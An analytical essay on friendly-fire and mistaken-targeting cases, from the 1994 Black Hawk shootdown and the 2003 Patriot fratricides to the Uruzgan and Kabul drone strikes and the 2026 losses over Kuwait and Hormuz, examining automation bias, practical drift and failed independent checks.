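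May was farther away and looked for two to three seconds. He saw two helicopters but could not tell what kind they were. He answered "Tally two," which he later said meant only that he had them in sight. Wickson took it as agreement, and the board blamed May for not correcting him. But the military judge who examined the charges against May thought that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which would mean that Wickson made the decision before he had a second opinion.

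May's confirmation would have been a poor check even if it had come in time. Wickson had asked him to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds instead of asking what he saw, so May knew the expected answer before he looked. Wickson, a captain, was also unlikely to question a brief, untroubled call from his own squadron commander. May told GAO, "We should have taken another pass."

### What the AWACS crew knew

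People on the AWACS had the information that would have saved the helicopters. The en-route controller had talked to the Black Hawk crews by radio and knew they had left Zakhu. The crews gave their destination by a code name, but he did not look it up and assumed they would stay near the edge of the zone. About seven minutes before the shootdown, the helicopters' friendly IFF replies began to reappear on the AWACS screens, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes, until the F-15s came so close that the symbols overlapped.

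Four officers in the crew had access to these replies, but none told the F-15 pilots that friendly aircraft were nearby. A warning would almost certainly have prevented the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994).

The crew were working together for the first time. Their commander had flown one mission in three months and was not currently qualified. Two experienced instructors were on board to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

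The crew also removed a useful reminder of the helicopters from their screens. When the AWACS lost the helicopters among the mountains, the "H" that marked them stayed on the display without a track. The surveillance officer sent an arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it but got no answer, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The crew then deleted the "H". The senior director later testified that they did not want to show a helicopter in the wrong place to commanders on the ground, who saw the same display.

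Another officer on board, known as the airborne command element, represented the operation's headquarters. The board quoted a former commander who said that this officer had no power to make decisions, but GAO found that he had the authority to stop fighters from attacking. Another officer in the same post had used that authority a week earlier, when F-15 pilots ignored several calls to break off an interception before they obeyed.

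On 14 April the command officer heard the F-15s' radio calls and did not intervene. He testified that he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap, did not believe the pilots had committed themselves to an attack, and was surprised by their speed. The pilots should have reported the unidentified helicopters to him but did not. GAO thought it hard to say whether a report would have changed the outcome. The officer had paid as little attention to the helicopters as the rest of the crew, so he might not have thought of them even after a report. But reporting would at least have slowed the pilots down, which was the purpose of the rule.

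The F-15 pilots could have waited. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. Rogers, by contrast, had less than four minutes and believed that his ship was under attack.

Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the operation, thought the F-15 pilots were partly competing with the F-16 pilots due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. F-16s had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill. This explanation is plausible, but Pilkington was not a neutral witness, because the Air Force admonished him over the shootdown and moved him to a post without a command.

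### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, looked for causes beyond the pilots. In his book *Friendly Fire*, he defines "practical drift" as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A unit adapts a rule to its own circumstances, and the new way becomes normal because it saves effort and nothing goes wrong. This becomes dangerous when another unit relies on the rule as written. Accounts by the GAO and by Leveson and colleagues contain several examples.

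| Written procedure | What people did | Effect on 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Commanders let the helicopters fly to Zakhu first | The F-15 pilots, who did not know of the exception, expected no friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft change their Mode I code and radio frequency at the border | Helicopter crews kept the settings for Turkey | The helicopter crews could not hear the F-15s preparing to attack |
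| The en-route controller hands aircraft over to the zone controller | The en-route controller kept the helicopters, which usually stayed near the border | The zone controller, who was responsible for the F-15s, was not following the Black Hawks |
| The daily flight order gives flying times | The order listed the helicopters "as required" | The F-15 pilots had no times to compare with their radar contact |
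| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to the command officer | F-15 pilots may not usually have done so | He waited for a request that never came |

Most of these departures had a sensible reason. The helicopters, for example, lacked the F-15s' anti-jamming radios and stayed on the en-route frequency as a safety measure. Under the operation's written order, F-15 pilots were to switch to ordinary radio mode when talking to several other types of aircraft without the equipment, but the list left out Black Hawks. The F-15 and Black Hawk crews therefore could not have talked to each other even on the same frequency.

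Pilkington had some reason to think that all was well. He often rode in the helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to be tracking them. He also flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules. Pilkington assumed that every squadron had the schedules, but the F-15 pilots did not have them.

Drift helps explain why so many checks failed at once. The belief that no friendly helicopters were in the zone influenced how Wickson read the IFF, what he saw on his pass and what he asked May to confirm, so the pilots' checks were not independent. The AWACS crew had better information than the pilots, but failed because local habits had left it unclear whose job it was to follow the helicopters and warn the fighters.

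Leveson and colleagues dispute part of Snook's account. He blames a broken computer terminal that had separated the en-route and zone controllers, who normally sat side by side. They reply that the en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat together.

Drift also explains the F-15 pilots' conduct less well than that of the other crews. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had ignored an order to break off. The operation's director of operations then told their representative that the command officer's word was final and that they must follow the written rules. Officials told GAO that all the fighter crews knew about this, though GAO could not confirm that May had been at the meeting. The officials blamed poor discipline. If the pilots ignored such a recent reminder, they had not drifted from a forgotten rule.

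In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters locked their radars onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the jets. This account comes from a book by a victim's mother, which Leveson and colleagues cite. Commanders could weigh such complaints against the operation's record of more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident. The helicopters got new radios after the shootdown.

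The other changes mostly gave people separate information about who was flying. Commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades and required every crew to confirm by voice that their aircraft's Mode IV worked before entering the zone. They also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters.

The military investigated 14 officers and convicted none. Only the AWACS senior director, Captain Jim Wang, faced a court martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty. The Air Force dropped its charges against May, reprimanded both pilots and later barred them from flying for three years. Although catching misidentifications was part of the AWACS crew's job, the officer investigating the crew advised against homicide charges because he saw the pilots' mistake as a separate act that the crew could not have foreseen.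 Having several people check a target can make each less answerable for the result.

### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

Much less is public about the American jets lost to friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. Three F-15Es taking part in the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March. All six crew members ejected and survived.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the three F-15Es by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) quotes the statement, which puts the losses at 7:03 a.m. Kuwaiti time. Kuwait accepted responsibility, according to *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (The Daily Beast, 2026). In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*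 (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also counted all three as friendly-fire losses. That count supports the official classification but does not establish who fired or why.

The Wall Street Journal reported more specifically that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Its sources were three people familiar with the first findings, and Reuters could not verify their account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. CENTCOM declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved because the investigation was still open. The two accounts are compatible, since air defences can include fighters as well as missile batteries.

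The Kuwaitis had reason to be afraid, because an Iranian drone had recently got through their defences and killed six American soldiers at a port. According to the Journal's sources, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, the Kuwaitis labelled the jets hostile before anyone had identified them, much as happened with tracks from Iran on the Vincennes.

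It is unclear from the sources whether the pilot identified the jets himself or relied on someone else's identification. If a ground controller had already called them hostile, the pilot's decision to fire may have added no independent evidence that they were. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces magazine that the incident was "perplexing", because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such incidents.

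A pilot who mistakes one jet in a group for an enemy will probably mistake the others too, just as Wickson's misidentification led to both Black Hawks being shot down. The pilot who fired three missiles therefore may not have had three real chances to notice his mistake.

In its statement, CENTCOM did not say what the IFF equipment showed, how close the Kuwaiti pilot came, how long he had to decide, or whether anyone checked with the Americans. They should have known where their own jets were, so a call to them could have provided the independent check.

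### Near the Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was rescued by an uncrewed boat. Two days later CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. CENTCOM said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had earlier launched several drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way.

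The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", because there was nothing friendly about it. The new term is vaguer, since in ordinary English it could also describe a mistaken attack on civilians.

The preliminary finding also leaves unclear why the F-16 was lost, what type of aircraft fired and whether that aircraft had a pilot on board. Someone may have misidentified the jet as an Iranian aircraft or drone, or the missile may have homed in on the F-16 after someone aimed it at a real drone.

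## Patriot missile crews and allied aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, unlike in the 1994 shootdown of the Black Hawks, a computer made the first identification. The computer of the US Army's Patriot missile system twice labelled an allied jet as an enemy missile. Patriot units fired both times and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The system remains central to American air defence. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) describes agreements that the Pentagon announced in August to triple production of Patriot missiles.

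### How Patriot identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two people run the engagement. A battalion command post directs several batteries. The radar tracks whatever flies within range, and the computer classifies each track by comparing its flight path and other features, including any failure to answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, with stored criteria. The types include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which destroy radars by homing in on their signals. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen.

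What happens next depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two basic modes and a variant improvised in 2003. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His magazine article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) also describes a setting that the Army introduced after the war.

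| Setting | If nobody acts | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot does not fire | Authorises each engagement (in the loop) |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Patriot fires | Can stop the engagement (on the loop) |
| Automatic, launchers on standby (some units, after 22 March 2003) | Patriot does not fire | Switches launchers to ready, after which Patriot fires by itself |
| Automatic with "Weapon Safe" (added after the war) | Patriot does not fire | Explicitly consents to each engagement |

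In every setting, the crew have to judge whether the computer's label is right. They can query the track, compare it with information from outside the battery, hold fire if the mode allows it, and abort a missile in flight.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many kinds of aircraft, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify an object. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles fly too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but according to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" about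 Patriot and kept relying on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado, 22 March

At 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

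The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles worldwide, not on those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted Mode IV IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight, and they thought a power failure was the most likely reason. The cockpit did not display some failures of this kind, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

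The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode I, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, loading the codes would not have helped.

The crew also lacked a wider view of the air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) concludes that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode IV, which failed.

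The computer had already used the lack of a reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, among other features, to classify the track as a missile. Treating the missing reply as confirmation of that classification therefore counted the same evidence twice.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and the witness statements, but the two estimates may start from different moments. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But Patriot instructors had taught the crew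 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and it blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation and IFF procedures.

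### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the other crew had thought was coming at them. The military reported no casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

The pilot believed the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile battery, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But a radar lock shows only that someone is tracking an aircraft, not who. The board's public summary does not include how long the pilot had to decide or whether he checked with anyone. An AWACS radar plane might have been able to tell him whose radar it was. Other allied pilots made "frantic calls" to AWACS crews when Patriot radars locked on to them, according to the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth,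 quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Some also manoeuvred violently or released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar.

Knowing where the American batteries were would have corrected the F-16 pilot's mistake, but the radar lock would still have been dangerous, since a Patriot crew had just killed two allied airmen.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

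After the loss of the Tornado, some units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The second fatal mistake happened under this arrangement.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 AWACS radar aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. A Patriot battalion near Karbala tracked them as unknown aircraft, and its system did not match its tracks with the E-3's. Patriot then showed a ballistic missile heading for the area the battalion was defending. The operator ordered the batteries to switch their launchers to operate mode, and a few seconds later Patriot fired automatically, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the leading jet.

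The order was in effect the human decision to fire, although the person who gave it may not have meant to attack. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", because he wanted to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode a ready launcher would fire at once, so the step improvised to allow a second look triggered the firing instead.

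CNA found that the operator gave the order without examining the track and had not been following the other information available to him, including the report that the jets were friendly. Nobody therefore used the approval step to check the target.

Accounts differ on how the launch came about. Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes an order from the command centre to launch two missiles, not an order to get ready. Hawley's version explains how the standby arrangement could produce a launch that nobody intended, and the summary may have left out that step. A later CNA study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In each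 version, the human check failed in the same way.

The sources also disagree about what Patriot detected. CNA and Central Command write that Patriot misidentified the jet as a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false track where there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. If he is right, the E-3's report would not have directly contradicted the missile track, because it concerned a different object, but it would still have warned the operator that friendly aircraft were in the area.

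The operators thought they had confirmation. One battery reported a missile, the command centre also designated the track a missile, and seconds later a second battery reported that the missile was heading for it. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary. But all the reports came from the same type of equipment, and interference could have misled more than one radar. Nobody consulted the E-3 radar aircraft, which had a separate view of the sky.

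CNA identifies several earlier chances to prevent the shootdown. Planners put the batteries in the Karbala area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The E-3's crew did not work with the Patriot crews towards a shared picture of the airspace, and the Patriot operators did not discuss the engagement with higher headquarters, which might have known more.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire even in self-defence. Because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission to fire, the restriction largely took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came.

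### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied jets. Hawley gives the friendly-fire rate as 18 percent. With so few engagements, this figure is a poor estimate of Patriot's long-run error rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent even if the engagements were independent, and they were not, because the crews shared software, training and a crowded sky. The count also excludes any occasion when a crew recognised a false label and held fire.

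The two shootdowns look rare relative to the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, at roughly one for every 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the some 60 Patriot batteries in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely fault could kill someone.

Enemy targets were rare here too, with nine real missiles among 41,000 flights. If Patriot had mislabelled one flight in every 4,600 as a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. A crew who saw the missile symbol therefore had much less reason to believe it than during the kind of heavy missile attack that Patriot's designers had prepared for. Patriot still did its main job well. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

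### Why the crews trusted the label

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry records, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

Hawley traces the shootdowns to choices that engineers, trainers and commanders had made over many years. Designers had automated some functions and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could perform them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the faults, and the warnings were never included in crew training or operating procedures. Crews therefore still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

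Training reinforced this belief. Crews practised set drills and evaluators judged them on those drills, so crews could qualify without ever questioning a doubtful track. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key jobs in the control van and the battalion command post. Its air defence culture emphasised quick reactions and "trusting the system without question". Hawley concludes that all this produced automation bias, which researchers have also found in laboratory experiments.

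In 1992, Hawley had written a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But a case study cannot show how much each cause contributed, and crews with the same training and culture also fired at nine real missiles.

His diagnosis also fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. The Patriot operator who engaged the F/A-18 had useful information and did not look at it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, no IFF response and almost nothing else, so even a more sceptical crew would have had little evidence to prove the computer wrong. They could have waited, but only by accepting the risk that the missile was real.

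### More control, and whether people can exercise it

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. Mode IV IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis did not share and match their tracks well enough. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war its crews fought. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

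The first two of these shortfalls concern the information an operator needs to use his authority, and only the last concerns the authority itself. Giving more control to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or delivered the crew's missing communications equipment.

Hawley had similarly recommended in 2004 that soldiers, not the automated system, should make the final decision to fire. By 2017 he doubted whether people could reliably supervise a complex automated system, and he calls reliable supervision "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Operators who watch a screen for hours while nothing unusual happens find it hard to stay alert. They also lose track of the situation, so when something goes wrong they notice it late and need time to understand it before they can act. Over the longer term, they may lose the skills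 they need to take over.

More training only partly solves the problem, because it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which the operator matters most. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job. He also complains that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the requirement for "positive human control." In his view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

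Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because people who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrived at once. He wants crews who know from experience when to trust the system and when to examine its output more closely.

A Navy captain on an Aegis ship had a control room full of advisers and operators to help decide whether to fire, whereas a Patriot battery relied on two people in a van.

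In 2006 the Army tested a new battalion command centre, similar in concept to the control room on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which could take over firing decisions. Hawley wrote that the centre would have to be shown to give people a better picture of the air traffic quickly enough for them to use it. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". However, the crews were badly prepared, so the test was a poor measure of the centre itself.

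The Aegis record does not show that a larger team is safer either. On the Vincennes, having more people created more chances to repeat the same mistake. Nobody has compared Patriot and Aegis over similar engagements, so it is not known which arrangement leads to fewer errors. Hawley found that the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot never mentioned the Vincennes, although the two systems had much in common.

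### What has changed since

The Weapon Safe setting replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to an engagement, which removes the ambiguity in the order of 2 April. The operator can still consent without examining the track.

The Army also changed its rules for the automatic mode. A later manual, quoted by Brookings, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode but typically use the automatic one. This rule protects aircraft only if Patriot classifies them correctly. In 2003, Patriot fired at both allied jets after labelling a track as a missile, so the rule would not have protected either of them.

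According to Hawley, the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. The Army has added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors use scenarios like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the computer's labels. As of 2017, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

Training has changed less than Hawley wanted. His team tried a course that gave crews repeated practice on difficult cases under expert instructors, with good results. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, he wrote in Armed Forces Journal. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 he reported that crews testing new Patriot software still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the test script.

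## Drone strikes after hours of watching: Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a minute at most to decide, but American drone crews have also misidentified targets after watching them for hours. In two such cases, everyone they were watching was a civilian. In Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, they followed a group of vehicles for three and a half hours before helicopters attacked. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, they followed a car for eight hours before the strike.

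Much more is public about Uruzgan. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the attack for the US command in Afghanistan, and his 2,000 pages of files include a transcript of what the drone crew said to each other. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses that transcript. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from the wider files in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a series on his blog, Geographical Imaginations.

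### Three and a half hours over Uruzgan

A US Special Forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Khod, with 30 Afghan soldiers and police, to look for a bomb factory. The Taliban knew the team was coming, and the team intercepted radio messages calling fighters together. When the crew of an AC-130 gunship saw vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village, the team assumed they were carrying the fighters. Only the vehicles' presence in the area linked them to the messages. The passengers were mostly Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers and people taking their children to visit relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

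The team's air controller, who directed aircraft on behalf of the ground commander, said at 04:55 that the vehicles "are bad" and that the team would have to gather enough evidence to attack. He planned to have the gunship fire in front of the vehicles to stop them. The gunship's crew suggested first using a Predator drone to look for weapons, and he agreed, adding that the team would "really like to take out those trucks". So the drone's crew, who began watching at about 05:10, had the task of finding evidence that would permit an attack, and nobody had asked them to find out who the passengers were.

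The crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada included a pilot, a sensor operator who aimed the camera, and an intelligence coordinator. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed their observations to the coordinator. The analysts could not speak to the controller in Afghanistan, so he learned what they saw only if the pilot told him.

At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles, and asked why they had not said "possible child". He then told the controller about "two possible children". The analysts' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, did not contain the word "possible". At 05:41 the crew saw what looked like a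 scuffle in the back of a truck, and the pilot reported the possible use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

Two hours later the pilot again told the controller about two possible children. The controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The crew settled on early teens, the analysts agreed on "adolescents", and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that the description changed during this two-minute exchange although nothing on the ground had.

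Another assessment never reached the controller. By 07:00 the vehicles had turned west, away from the Special Forces. The controller wondered whether they were leaving or trying to "flank" his team (go round and attack from the side). At 07:10 the lead analyst wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, and later that they were too far away to be flanking. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot did not pass on the analyst's view. The pilot later told McHale that he had made the "conservative" call because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. That call did not guard against the other possible mistake, which was to strike people who posed no threat.

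### The objection that stayed in Kandahar

Officers at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar were watching the same video. The night duty officer, who had been in the post for three weeks, did not wake anyone senior. Shortly after 08:00, his replacement fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that he saw no hostile act or intent. He thought any child the analysts could recognise on such poor video must be fairly young. He also thought a few rifles proved little, because he said everybody in the country had a weapon. The officers decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

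A search would have provided an independent check by producing information that the video could not. But the ground commander did not know about this plan, and the officers in Kandahar did not know that he was about to attack. He insisted that he had reported his intention between 08:20 and 08:30, while the day duty officer insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had heard of it. McHale's team could not settle the matter, because its transcripts of the commander's pre-attack reports stopped at 06:50. Meanwhile, the commander had concluded from new radio intercepts that the Taliban were surrounding his men.

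At about 08:45 two Kiowa helicopters attacked the convoy. Their crews expected dozens of Taliban fighters. After the first salvo they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped firing, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. This was the only human check that interrupted the attack.

The passengers had no weapons. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Some accounts give 15 or 16 dead. Holder attributes the lower count to the American investigators and the count of 23 to village elders, but the Army made 23 compensation payments for the dead.

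### How a guess becomes a fact

Doubt can disappear as a report passes from person to person, even if nobody lies. At 05:34 the drone pilot reported one "possible rifle". Two minutes later, the log in Kandahar recorded a message from the ground commander that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons".

The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The commander had declared an "AirTIC", an informal Special Forces term for wanting aircraft nearby in case fighting broke out. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it was for a "TIC", or troops in contact, which means that soldiers are already exchanging fire. Shortly after take-off, the lieutenant leading the helicopters said by radio that the team faced 35 to 50 Taliban and two or three trucks "with heavy weapons". More than an hour later, the drone pilot told the controller that he had not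 yet seen a mortar or anything like it.

Each person shortened the message or replaced a vague description with a standard term, and the next person could not tell how sure the previous one had been. Suppose an attack is justified only if the passengers have weapons, there are no civilians among them, and they are preparing to attack. If each condition is 70 percent likely (an invented number) and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. In practice they would tend to be true or false together, which raises the chance, but it cannot exceed 70 percent. A commander who hears three plain statements without the word "possible" may think that all three are almost certainly true.

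McHale put much of the blame on the drone crew. One of his investigators marked 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm a target, and 13 where they had changed the analysts' assessments to match. The crew's commanding officer replied that the controller had been leaning towards an attack before the drone arrived. Gregory thinks both McHale and the officer were right, and the controller's words at 04:55 support the officer's account. The drone crew removed evidence that might have made the ground commander doubt the threat, but they did not invent the threat themselves.

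General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. He also ordered new training and agreed to drop the term "military-aged male", which the drone crew had used for the passengers. McHale thought the term had come to imply that any adult man was an enemy. Later Army guidance gave a similar warning about "flanking", according to Geographical Imaginations.

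### Following a white Corolla

In Kabul, the surveillance also began with a warning of an attack. On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, American officers received more than 60 reports of further threats, some contradictory, according to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, head of U.S. Central Command (2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Intelligence also pointed to a compound where the local branch of Islamic State, ISIS-K, was supposedly planning attacks. As many as six Reaper drones were watching the compound on the morning of 29 August when a white Corolla drove up.

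The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how analysts interpreted his movements. The article draws on 66 partly redacted pages that the *New York Times* obtained by suing Central Command.

| Local time | What the drones showed | What the watchers concluded | What Ahmadi was doing, according to the *Times* |
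|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Two men left the car at the suspected compound and received a bag | The car was part of the plot | Collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| 09:05 to 16:39 | The car made many stops, and men got in and out | The driver was taking an "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Several men loaded the car | The load was explosives | Taking containers of water home |
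| 16:51 | The car backed into a walled yard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man approached it | The yard was a staging point and the man an accomplice | Arriving home |

The strike cell, which was based in Qatar, fired a missile at 16:53. It killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and identified confirmation bias as one of the causes. Khan defines this as a tendency to look for, analyse or remember information in a way that supports an existing belief. Confirmation bias resembles the "scenario fulfilment" that doctors proposed to explain the Vincennes case, but on the Vincennes people reported a descent that the radar had not measured. In Kabul the men did load the car carefully, and the mistake was to treat this as a sign of explosives.

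An observation is evidence for a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that the driver is a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 4. The watchers then see him do five ordinary things, such as dropping off a passenger, and judge each to be twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. Their odds double five times, to 32 to 4, which is a chance of 89 percent. If an innocent driver is just as likely to do these things, their estimate should still be 20 percent. Watching for longer makes this error worse, because the watchers see more ordinary actions that they can misread.

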